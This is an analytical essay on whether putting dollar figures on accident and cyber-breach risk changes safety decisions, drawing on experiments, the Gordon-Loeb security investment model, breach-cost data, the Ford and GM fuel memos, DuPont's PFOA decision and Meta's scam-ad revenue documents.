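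This is the best experimental evidence here for the worry that a financial argument weakens support for safety that doesn't pay. The comparison with the group that got no arguments suggests that the business argument reduced support, rather than just raising it less than the alternative did. Still, it is one online experiment, 71% of the participants were in Britain, and nobody had to spend any money. It was also about the environment, and a manager who is legally responsible for employees' safety may be harder to talk out of protecting them.

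The participants expected the business argument to work better. Those who had heard the responsibility argument rated engaging companies in sustainability as harder than the other two groups did. The researchers recommend using both arguments and being open about cases where sustainability reduces profit. Their advice seems sensible for safety too, although no group in the experiment heard both arguments.

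In a dissertation at Western Michigan University, Hochmuth (2021) studied how the cost of a safety measure affects managers' decisions. In two online surveys of 75 managers each, participants read about a work area and said how likely they were to adopt a safety measure there. Hochmuth varied the cost of the measure and the percentage of behaviors and conditions in the area that were already safe. Managers said they were less likely to adopt the measure when it cost more and when the area was already safer.

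The second survey also varied the injury, which could be an amputation, a strain or sprain, or a cut or puncture. The type of injury affected managers' decisions, but Hochmuth found no significant evidence that it changed the effect of cost. A higher cost seems to have discouraged managers even when a worker could lose a limb. But with only 75 participants, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

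Hochmuth did not compare financial arguments with other kinds, so these surveys don't show whether putting a price on an amputation would make an argument more or less persuasive. They do show that managers weigh the cost of prevention even when no one has calculated the cost of the accident. A safety officer may therefore have more success persuading managers by finding a cheaper safeguard than by producing a larger estimate of the loss.

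### Whether thinking about money makes people less ethical

Some psychologists have made the broader claim that merely being reminded of money makes people behave worse. *Seeing green* (Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues, 2013) tested this in four studies using "priming", which means exposing people to an idea without telling them why. Participants unscrambled phrases related to money, for example, or looked at pictures of it. They reported more unethical intentions than a control group and were more likely to adopt what the researchers called a "business decision frame", in which people think narrowly about costs, benefits and their own interests.

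If this result were reliable, every safety estimate in dollars would carry a risk, because a manager who read that a fire would cost $5 million might start to think like a trader and care less about the people in the building. The result would also support the second explanation for the extra accidents in Chile.

But money priming has a poor record in replications. In the Many Labs project (2014), research groups repeated well-known psychology experiments, including one that used a faint picture of banknotes, and found essentially no effect of the picture across 36 samples. That experiment measured people's support for the social system, so this result does not directly refute Kouchaki and colleagues' finding. Still, money-priming experiments whose researchers committed to a method and analysis in advance have tended to show effects close to zero.

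A safety officer's cost estimate is also much more explicit than a hint in a word puzzle. It gives the manager a reason to act, and the danger is that the manager will accept it as the only reason. The sustainability experiment came much closer to testing that danger than the priming studies did, so critics of financial arguments should rely on it instead.

### What workers believe

Managers also have to persuade the people who do the dangerous work. After meeting with safety managers at a mining company where two workers had recently died, Sandman developed the argument that workers find the financial case more credible. Sandman told the managers that employees may ignore safety rules because they think management wants them to, especially when management claims that safety is its top priority. The managers objected that safety really was the top priority at their company.

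Sandman replies that employees learn to tell which rules management enforces and which exist for show, and that exaggeration is one sign that a rule is for show. He imagines two factories that have stopped polluting a stream. One says it cares more about fish than profit, while the other says its lawyers, regulators and neighbors left it no choice. Sandman expects people to believe the second factory and to suspect the first of lying about having stopped polluting as well as about its motives.

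He doesn't want companies to drop the moral case, because some workers would be offended that their employer protects them for the sake of profit. He advises making both arguments, the moral one for idealists and the financial one for cynics. One of the safety experts who read his draft disagreed and called values "an easier pitch" that lets executives look like the leaders they want to be.

Sandman offers no survey or experiment on what workers believe. The Chilean pamphlets urged workers to take part in prevention without mentioning the cost of accidents, and accidents fell. So workers can respond to a safety message that makes no financial argument, although these workers might have responded better to one that did.

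### Pressure from outside

Companies may also act because outsiders force them to. Sandman thinks this is why they made more progress on pollution than on safety. Environmental groups, regulators and neighbors pushed them to cut pollution, but there is "no safety Greenpeace" and trade unions have other priorities as well.

Surveys of sustainability staff suggest the same. GlobeScan's *Sustainability Professionals See a Divide in How Sustainability Is Viewed Internally* (2026) found that 74% of respondents said their senior leaders treated sustainability as risk management and compliance, while only 39% said leaders saw it as a core driver of long-term strategy. Trellis reports that regulation has become the main driver of corporate sustainability work, and that business reasons such as growth and innovation are less prominent than a decade ago. Staff may misjudge their leaders, and these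 findings concern sustainability, not safety.

Stronger evidence comes from Bangladesh. Boudreau (2023) worked with 29 multinational clothing companies that had agreed to make their suppliers follow a local law requiring safety committees of managers and workers. The companies enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories for nearly a year. Compliance rose, and according to Brahm and colleagues, visits to the factories' medical clinics fell.

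The factories presumably had a financial reason to comply, because they depend on these companies for orders. But they were responding to a customer that was checking on them, which is harder for a manager to ignore than an estimate of what an accident might cost. Boudreau's experiment also can't separate the effect of the threat to the factories' business from the effect of someone starting to enforce the law. Pressure can have side effects too, since a fine may lead managers to see a legal duty as something they can pay to ignore.

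## Setting security budgets from estimated cyber losses

Companies promote dollar estimates harder in computer security than in other kinds of safety work, partly because security chiefs have little else to show. They can't count the break-ins their teams prevented, whereas a hospital can count its injured nurses. Boards have also become worried about cyber risk. In a 2020 survey of 168 US executives sponsored by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, 74% named it among the top three risks to their companies. Yet when PwC surveyed 693 corporate directors, 87% said they were very familiar with their company's strategy, but only 32% said they understood its cyber vulnerabilities very well.

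Many companies, including PwC, now sell help with setting security budgets from estimated cyber losses. Most organizations that publish figures on whether dollar estimates work also earn money from security products or advice.

### What the board sees

Boards usually get a chart that colors each risk red, amber or green according to how likely and how serious someone thinks it is. PwC found that many companies' charts were just spreadsheets of subjective low, medium and high scores. A board can't tell from such a chart whether it is worth spending $400,000 to move a risk from red to amber, or whether one red risk is a hundred times worse than another.

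Jones recommends giving the board a graph of the organization's total yearly exposure in dollars, quarter by quarter, with the average and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Staff can convert other measurements, such as employees' security awareness, into dollars in the same way.

PwC describes a financial company whose security chief can tell the board that the company has $750 million of cyber risk and that the current program removes $520 million of it. This is clearer than color-coded risk ratings, but nobody can observe the $520 million of losses that didn't happen. The board also can't tell from these totals what another $1 million of spending would achieve, which it needs to know to set a budget.

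In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), James Russell, who leads digital risk management at the oil company BP, explained the company's use of these figures by saying that "dollar value is something everyone understands." Silas Bartlett of the bank NatWest said that his team started from what it wanted to report to the board and worked backwards. He conceded that banks have decades of data on bad loans and nothing similar on cyberattacks, so people ask how the team can be sure of its numbers. One of its answers is to test what happens if an assumption is wrong by 10%. That is a small error to test, since experienced engineers who analyzed the same ammonia plant usually disagreed by a factor of 10 or more.

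### The 37% limit

Once a board has estimated the expected loss, it still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the best-known answer, that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects.

Their model covers one set of information, such as a customer list. L is the chance that someone attacks it multiplied by what a successful attack would cost the firm. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm gains

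[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. That point depends on how quickly S falls. In one of the two families of curves Gordon and Loeb studied, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is.

Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of being attacked, half of attacks succeed (v = 0.5), and a successful attack would cost $1 million. L is then $400,000, and the expected loss is $200,000. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and halving it again takes another $200,000. The best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, or $41,421, about 21% of the expected loss. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35% and reduces the expected loss by about $58,600. Spending $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, leaving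 no net gain.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best amount to spend is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. In the example, the limit is about $73,600. The reason is easiest to see in their other family, S = v^(αz+1), where the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (ln x)/x, with x = −αvL ln v. This share is never larger than 1/e, or 36.8%.

This second family also has the awkward implication that the most exposed information would get no added protection. With the same α and L, the firm should spend nothing extra if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or if v is above about 0.7, because protecting it would cost too much.

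The limit comes from the shape of the curves. In both families, the first dollar reduces the risk the most, each further dollar reduces it a little less, and no amount of money eliminates it. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm already has basic security, so it can add protection in small amounts with no fixed cost. They left open whether the limit holds for every curve that meets their general conditions.

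Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, about 37% of the expected loss, does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves relating spending to risk that meet the model's original conditions but put the best spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, it came close to 100%. In these last cases, each dollar buys nearly the same reduction in risk until the risk is gone. If $190,000 would completely remove a $200,000 expected loss, and half the money would remove half the loss, the firm should spend all $190,000. Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the limit with curves that departed further from the original model.

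Practitioners still use the 37% limit. Active Cyber (2026) called the model a "widely applied" benchmark in an article about a forum that Gordon and Loeb helped organize. But Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either of the model's original families of functions describes a real security problem. A firm can tell whether the 37% limit applies to it only if it knows how its own risk falls with spending, and in that case it can calculate the best budget directly.

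The model also leaves out catastrophic losses and losses to anyone other than the firm, both of which matter for safety. It excludes catastrophic losses because a firm would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. If a breach in the example also cost customers as much as it cost the firm, the best amount to spend for the firm and its customers combined would be $100,000, but the firm would still spend only $41,421.

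### What incidents cost the firms that suffer them

A security chief who replaces a red risk rating with an accurate dollar figure may find that the figure is small. *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016) describes a study of 12,000 incidents in the United States by RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky. The typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, Romanosky cited an estimate that businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud.

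He concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive to increase their investment in data security". In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) inferred that it often makes business sense to spend too little on security and pay for the breaches. Both conclusions are more believable than most figures in this field because neither helps anyone sell security products. RAND, a nonprofit, paid for the study itself, though the data came from Advisen, a company that serves insurers.

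Romanosky also suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing." That would be true only if the firms' costs covered most of the harm. He counted what companies spend on investigating a breach, notifying and supporting customers, providing credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits, but not the time customers spend sorting out a stolen identity.

The larger problem with budgeting from the $200,000 figure is that it is a typical loss, not an expected loss. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, analyzes newer records from the successor to Advisen's database. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 but the average was $14 million, because a few incidents caused very large losses. The institute estimates that a typical organization has about a 9% chance of a significant incident each year. Multiplying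 that chance by the median gives an expected loss of about $56,000 a year, while multiplying it by the average gives about $1.3 million. In principle, the calculation should use the average, but that average is too high for a small firm because the largest losses happen mostly at large companies.

| Company's annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile loss | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | 121 |
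| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 34 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $466,700 | $12.3 million | 26 |
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 25 |

The newer data partly support Romanosky. Cyentia's trend line for the median loss rose from 0.08% of revenue in 2008 to 0.65% in 2024, which most companies could still absorb. But the worst 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue, and a loss that large could bankrupt a small company.

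These figures depend heavily on how the analyst summarizes them. Cyentia's median for the whole decade is $603,000, but its trend line reaches $2.9 million for 2024. Cyentia calls its numbers conservative because they mostly leave out indirect losses. But they could also be too high, since they exclude incidents whose cost nobody published, and many of those probably cost little. Cyentia sells risk data to companies, so it benefits from interest in the subject whether its estimates are high or low.

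Losses also depend on the kind of incident. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, had a median cost of about $3.2 million by 2024, about 20 times the 2008 figure. For accidental disclosures of data and misuse by insiders, the median fell from about $150,000 to $6,900. A company loses sales when ransomware stops production, but much of the harm may fall on customers when an employee accidentally exposes their records. A company that set its budget by these figures would spend mostly on preventing ransomware and little on protecting privacy.

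Recent attacks show how large rare losses can be. Kovacs (2026), in *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack*, reports that Ahold Delhaize expected to lose €200 million to €250 million of sales in one quarter and lowered its forecast for the year. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because a grocer doesn't have to pay for food it never stocks. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) puts the damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at $2.5 billion and describes it as a blow to the British economy. If that amount includes losses at suppliers and dealers, the carmaker's own estimate of its expected loss would omit them.

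Insurance claims have the same lopsided pattern. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. The true gap may be smaller, because large companies often have large deductibles and therefore no reason to file small claims.

IBM, which sells security products and services, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). A security chief who wants a bigger budget will probably cite that figure. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), security teams "quietly use" IBM's annual report to justify the next year's budget. IBM's average is about eight times Cyentia's median of $603,000 but only about a third of Cyentia's average. A finance chief who wanted to refuse the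 request could cite Cyentia's median, and both executives would be quoting the data accurately.

### What adopters report

Gartner announced in 2023 that only 36% of organizations that had adopted cyber risk quantification had achieved "action-based results" and predicted that, by 2025, half of cybersecurity leaders would have tried and failed to use it to drive decisions. Graham (2023), in *Six Good Reasons Half of Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ) Programs May Fail*, quotes both statements. Graham was vice president of marketing at RiskLens, the software company where Jones worked, and so had an interest in offering a solution.

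In Gartner's small 2021 survey of adopters of cyber risk quantification, more than half had trouble getting the business to act on their loss estimates. Three of their five most common uses for the estimates involved telling people how much risk there was. FAIR Institute's *Gartner Survey Finds Widespread Planning, Adoption of Cyber Risk Quantification* reports that 78% used quantification to rank risks, which is a sensible use for such rough estimates, while 46% were trying to connect it to business action.

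PwC reports that fewer than 15% of companies are "very successful" at getting better insights for decisions, but it doesn't say which companies the percentage is based on. If it is based only on companies that had quantified their risks, most of them were not very successful. If it is based on all companies, most of those that had quantified their risks may have been very successful, because only 17% of cyber managers in PwC's survey from the same period said their companies had done so at all. PwC sells help with quantification, so either reading serves its commercial interests.

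PwC's examples are more informative about what changes. A Fortune 100 company that had relied on past incidents and used the same controls everywhere began to adjust its security spending plant by plant. This changed how the company divided its budget but did not necessarily increase the total.

The method's promoters report much better results than Gartner does. In the FAIR Institute's *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2025), 90% of organizations that had adopted its method reported success. The respondents worked in cyber risk management, so many were judging their own work. In the institute's 2026 survey, 29% of respondents said risk management had helped to optimize security spending, and 16% said it had helped to justify the budget. On a combined measure of these two outcomes, the figure was 29% both for respondents who were very successful with the method and for respondents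 overall. Respondents could choose only three outcomes, so the greater number who chose risk reduction may have left less room for other answers. Still, the survey contains no evidence that success with the method led to better budgets.

The institute also reports that boards used cyber risk information at 63% of organizations in 2026, up from under 50% a year earlier. This doesn't prove that dollar figures are influencing boards, because the rise may be an artifact of the surveys. The share of organizations describing their programs as very mature fell from 43% to 11% between the same two surveys. Programs don't decay that quickly, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of people or asked them differently.

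Only 14% of organizations in the 2026 survey said that leaders of business units or products used the information, although these leaders decide whether to rush a release or buy a risky system. The FAIR Institute's *The Board Understands Risk. Does the Business?* concedes that "decision-making has not always moved outward" from the security team.

Gartner (2025) found that just 10% of non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't run the company, were strongly confident in the value of security spending. The result doesn't separate directors who see dollar figures from those who see colored charts. In Gartner's *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)* poll, nearly all adopters reported benefits and many reported more investment, but those organizations may already have been increasing their security budgets.

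None of these surveys compares similar decisions made with and without a dollar estimate, so the adopters' answers are better evidence that people like having the figures than that the figures change budgets.

### Disclosure rules and insurance

Investors and insurers can also put pressure on a company, whatever its own loss estimates are. In December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, began to apply new cybersecurity rules. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* explains that companies must describe their cybersecurity preparations in their annual reports and report serious incidents. They must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

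The rule does not require a company to spend anything on security, but it could raise spending by making breaches more embarrassing and by forcing boards to have a process they can describe in public. However, materiality depends on what matters to investors. An incident that costs 0.65% of revenue may not matter much to them, even if it matters a great deal to the customers whose records leaked.

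In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to rescind the part of its rule that requires incident reports. They argued, according to LexBlog, that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting requirements. Financial trade groups were still pressing for changes almost a year later, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). Companies that expect a rule to be rescinded have less reason to base their budgets on it.

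The SEC's rule reached nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so its effect on spending is hard to isolate. Cyentia found that over about 15 years, the chance of an incident fell by a third at the very largest companies and more than doubled at companies with less than $100 million in revenue. It speculates that regulation and bigger security budgets may have protected the largest companies. But most of that period came before the rule, so the rule can explain little of the decline.

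Insurance gives a company a more direct reason to spend on security if the insurer charges careful customers less or refuses to cover careless ones. Romanosky recommended such discounts, but his 2016 study, as quoted by OODA Loop, found "no evidence showing that firms are actually improving their posture" because of their insurance. The market was young then, with an estimated $2 billion in U.S. premiums. In the FAIR Institute's 2026 survey, 74% of respondents rated their organization's insurance coverage as highly mature. This indicates that insurance has become normal at large companies, but not that it has made them safer.

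Without discounts or conditions, insurance could reduce security spending. In the Gordon-Loeb example, an uninsured firm spends $41,421 on extra security. If a fixed-premium policy covered half of the loss, the first dollar of that spending would save the firm only a dollar, so it would buy no extra security. If the firm spent the $41,421 anyway, the insurer's expected claims would fall by about $29,000. The insurer could restore the firm's original incentive by taking that amount off the premium in return for the spending, provided it could check that the firm had bought the protection and was using it.

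## When the calculation favors leaving the danger in place

If preventing a failure costs more than the organization expects to lose from it, a money estimate becomes an argument for doing nothing. The chemical company DuPont and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provide better evidence of this than the Ford and General Motors memos that critics of financial arguments usually cite. Neither memo records a decision to let people burn. At both DuPont and Meta, most of the harm fell on outsiders, and the company could expect to pay for only a small part of it.

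### The Ford memo

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made an internal Ford document on deaths from leaking fuel famous. The document's central table compares the cost of a design change with the harm the change would prevent, and appears in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
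| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Vehicles changed | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The change costs almost three times as much as it saves. In the popular version of the story, Ford used this calculation to decide that paying the families of dead Pinto owners would be cheaper than fixing the car.

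Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected that version in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, Schwartz found that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators and that it covered American vehicles in general. The memo dealt with rollovers, not the fires after rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious, and it did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits.

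The table supports Schwartz. Its heading refers to the rollover test in a federal safety standard, and 12.5 million vehicles is far too many to be Pintos. The regulator expected Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto and a sister model to involve 1.4 million cars, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). The Pinto also went on sale in 1970, about three years before the memo, so the memo can't have decided its original design.

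None of this means the Pinto was safe. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites figures from Schwartz showing 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, slightly below the 7.3 for small cars in general. But in rear-end collisions with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into the second comparison, partly because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which doesn't have its fuel tank in the back.

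People also disagree about where Ford got the $200,000. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by Viscusi, traces it to damages in wrongful-death cases, while Schwartz attributed it to federal regulators. Schwartz is probably right, because a General Motors engineer used the same figure in 1973 and took it from a government study. If so, Ford was arguing that the change wasn't worth what it would cost the country, not that the deaths would be cheap for Ford.

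### Two dollars a car at General Motors

Edward Ivey, an engineer in GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote a page-and-a-half memo in June 1973. Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces most of it. Ivey assumed that at most 500 people a year died in GM cars in accidents with fuel-fed fires. He valued each death at $200,000 and divided the $100 million total by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which gave about $2.40 a car.

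He then estimated what it would be worth to prevent all such fires in new cars. About 11% of the cars on the road were from the current model year, so he assigned them 11% of the deaths, or 55. He divided the $11 million value of those deaths by the 5 million cars GM built each year and got $2.20 a car.

Both figures are much too low as a guide to how much GM should spend per new car to prevent fires, because each covers only one year of fires. With 41 million cars on the road and 5 million built each year, a GM car lasted about eight years. Over that time, fires would cost about $20 per car at Ivey's value of a life, or somewhat less after time discounting.

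Critics of GM have repeated the mistake. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents injured people, reports that GM expected to pay about $8.59 a car to protect fuel tanks. The firm subtracts Ivey's $2.40 and concludes that GM could save $6.19 a car by leaving the tanks alone. Against the full $20, the $8.59 change would have been worth making if it prevented a little under half of the deaths, so the calculation may well have favored the safer tank. I would not put much weight on this result, since the $8.59 comes from GM's opponents, and Ivey's 500 deaths included people who may have died from the impact before the fire reached them.

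Ivey also treated a social cost as a private one. He wrote that the deaths were "costing General Motors" $2.40 a car, but the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM* explains that the $200,000 was a government figure. It didn't measure what GM paid to bereaved families.

Jalopnik gives no evidence for its claim that managers read the memo and decided that $2.20 was too expensive. Ivey made no recommendation and ended the memo by calling a human death "really beyond value". The best evidence about his purpose is in notes that GM's lawyers took when they interviewed him in the early 1980s. He told them he had written the memo for Oldsmobile's management, to see "how much Olds could spend on fuel systems". He later testified that he couldn't remember why he wrote it. So someone at Oldsmobile probably wanted a spending limit, but nobody has shown that the company applied one.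 In 1999, a jury that heard about the memo nevertheless ordered GM to pay $4.9 billion, an amount later reduced.

### DuPont's three options

The evidence on DuPont is much richer. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct a decision the company made in May 1984.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. After two of seven babies born to exposed workers had birth defects, the company moved its female workers away from the chemical but did not warn the plant's neighbors. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found PFOA in it.

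The heads of DuPont's business units then met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without reducing them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. In a 2017 summary of the research, Shapira and Zingales write that the business side overruled those departments. DuPont kept using PFOA without reducing its emissions and more than doubled production.

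To find out whether this was profitable, Shapira and Zingales put a 1984 value on each side of the decision:

- **Profits from PFOA.** DuPont's managers thought that replacing the chemical would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. If those profits grew with inflation until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, they were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984. The discount rate here is about 17% a year, which allows for business risk.
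- **Cost of an incinerator.** A memo on the meeting put this at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a discount rate of 5.6% after inflation, it comes to $18.8 million.
- **Harm to the neighbors.** The estimate is $369 million. It covers six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, including 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. It values a death at $3.6 million in 1984 prices and leaves out all environmental damage.
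- **Penalties.** DuPont paid about $474 million in 2005, mostly to settle with its neighbors and fund health research and monitoring. It paid another $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 lawsuits. At 9.8% a year, the rate on short-term government debt in 1984, these payments were worth about $100 million.

Building the incinerator was clearly the best choice for society. Even if the $369 million estimate of the harm is ten times too high, an incinerator that prevented most of that harm would have been worth its $18.8 million cost.

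A company interested only in profit would compare the $18.8 million with $100 million multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Polluting was cheaper if that chance was below about 19%. Giving up PFOA altogether would have made no financial sense even if punishment were certain, because the profits were worth about 11 times the penalties.

The 19% threshold is approximate. The $18.8 million seems to cover running the incinerator forever. Running it only until 2013 would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. But DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951, so an incinerator built in 1984 wouldn't have prevented every penalty, which raises the threshold.

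Did the executives think their chance of being punished was below 19%? No document records their estimate. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been low, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events:

1. The neighbors found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for.
2. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realizing that a court could make the company hand them over.
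3. West Virginia had just begun to let people who were exposed to a chemical sue for the cost of medical monitoring.
4. The lawyer's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take part in a health study.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

This argument relies too much on hindsight. Almost any outcome looks unlikely once someone lists every step that led to it, and a different lawyer or study might have exposed DuPont. Regulators' limited knowledge of chemicals at the time is a better reason to think DuPont's chance of being exposed was low. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency briefly limited the penalties for companies that reported risks they had previously withheld. It received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

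The 1984 memo contained the profits and the price of the incinerator, but the researchers had to estimate the harm and the penalties themselves, so the case also isn't an example of managers misusing a monetized estimate of harm. The researchers found no clear evidence that executives consciously decided to hurt people, and according to the memo, there was a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. We therefore don't know whether a dollar figure for the neighbors' illnesses would have changed any minds. But the reconstruction does show that an accurate estimate of DuPont's own losses could easily have failed to justify even a cheap safeguard.

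### How delay shrinks a penalty

Shapira and Zingales write that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. That is roughly right for what DuPont paid, because about two fifths of the money was due in 2005. A penalty paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth less than half as much in 1984. The table uses their 9.8% discount rate and the incinerator's $18.8 million cost.

| Year in which DuPont pays $1 billion | Value of the penalty in 1984 | Chance of punishment below which polluting is cheaper |
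| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | $1 billion | 2% |
| 1994 | $393 million | 5% |
| 2005 | $140 million | 13% |
| 2017 | $46 million | 41% |

If the company had to pay any penalty immediately, even a small chance of punishment would have justified the incinerator. With payment delayed 33 years, the company could put its chance of being caught at 40% and still expect to save money by polluting. Settlements after 2017 hardly affect the result, because $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984.

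A low chance of detection and a long delay reinforce each other, and a company can lower the chance and lengthen the delay. A DuPont lawyer held workshops for employees on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1991 executives refused to fund a study of people's exposure, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont also raised its own limit for PFOA from 1 part per billion to 150 when tests near the plant found levels above the limit.

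For this reason, Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties alone would help. A company that faces a bigger penalty also has a stronger motive to hide what it knows. The two would rather reward whistleblowers, tax secret settlements and make more use of interest on damages for the period before judgment. Interest that ran from the time of the harm, at the rate the company uses to discount future payments, would remove the advantage of paying later.

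### Scam advertising at Meta

Meta's documents, unlike DuPont's, contain the comparison in the company's own numbers. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them in a November 2025 article that The Pulitzer Prizes republished among its winning work. In a November 2024 document, Meta put its revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months. In another document, the company anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion.

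According to the November document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation instead of voluntarily agreeing to vet advertisers more closely. Revenue isn't profit, but showing one more ad costs Meta very little, and the company takes in the $3.5 billion every six months.

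Delay and low detection can't explain this decision, because Meta expected the fines and considered them certain. They were just too small.

According to a February document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of 2025. That is about $135 million out of $90 billion. Even if the team had blocked only the riskier scam ads, it would have reached the limit after removing about 4% of them by revenue. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. The document is stronger evidence of cost-benefit discounting than either carmaker's memo, because it describes a constraint on safety staff and not just an estimate that someone might have used.

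A later Reuters article in the same collection reports that a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the big Chinese agencies whose accounts carried many of these ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

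Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view". He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that Meta has no policy of acting only when forced, and that the China team was always meant to be temporary. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports are an imperfect measure of scams. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and users who get no response may stop reporting. Stone could be right about the 0.15%, since a planning figure can look like a rule to someone outside the company. But the manager in charge of the work had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

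Taiwan is a useful test because the penalty changed there. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that Meta had decided against checking the identity of every advertiser worldwide. It estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and that having to block some advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Taiwan then threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers there.

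Taiwan's government says its stricter rules reduced investment scam ads by 96%. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification cut scam ads by up to 29%. They also found that Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. The threat changed Meta's decision in Taiwan, but the local figures overstate how much harm it prevented worldwide.

### Managers who will have moved on

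At DuPont and Meta, the company as a whole could profit from tolerating the harm. In *For Whom Does Safety Pay?* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the slogan "safety pays" fails for rare major accidents even when prevention would save the company money. The managers who could prevent such an accident have usually moved on before it happens, so they get credit for keeping costs down and someone else has to deal with the accident.

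Suppose a plant manager can save $500,000 a year by skipping maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by one in a thousand. For a company rich enough to pay for the disaster, this is a bad bargain, because it adds $5 million a year to the expected loss. But suppose the manager gets an extra $20,000 bonus each year for the saving and leaves after four years. The manager collects $80,000 and runs an added 0.4% risk of being in charge when the disaster happens. If that would cost the manager $5 million in future earnings, the expected personal loss is only $20,000.

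A better estimate of the company's loss does not fix this, because the manager may believe every number and still gain by skipping the maintenance.

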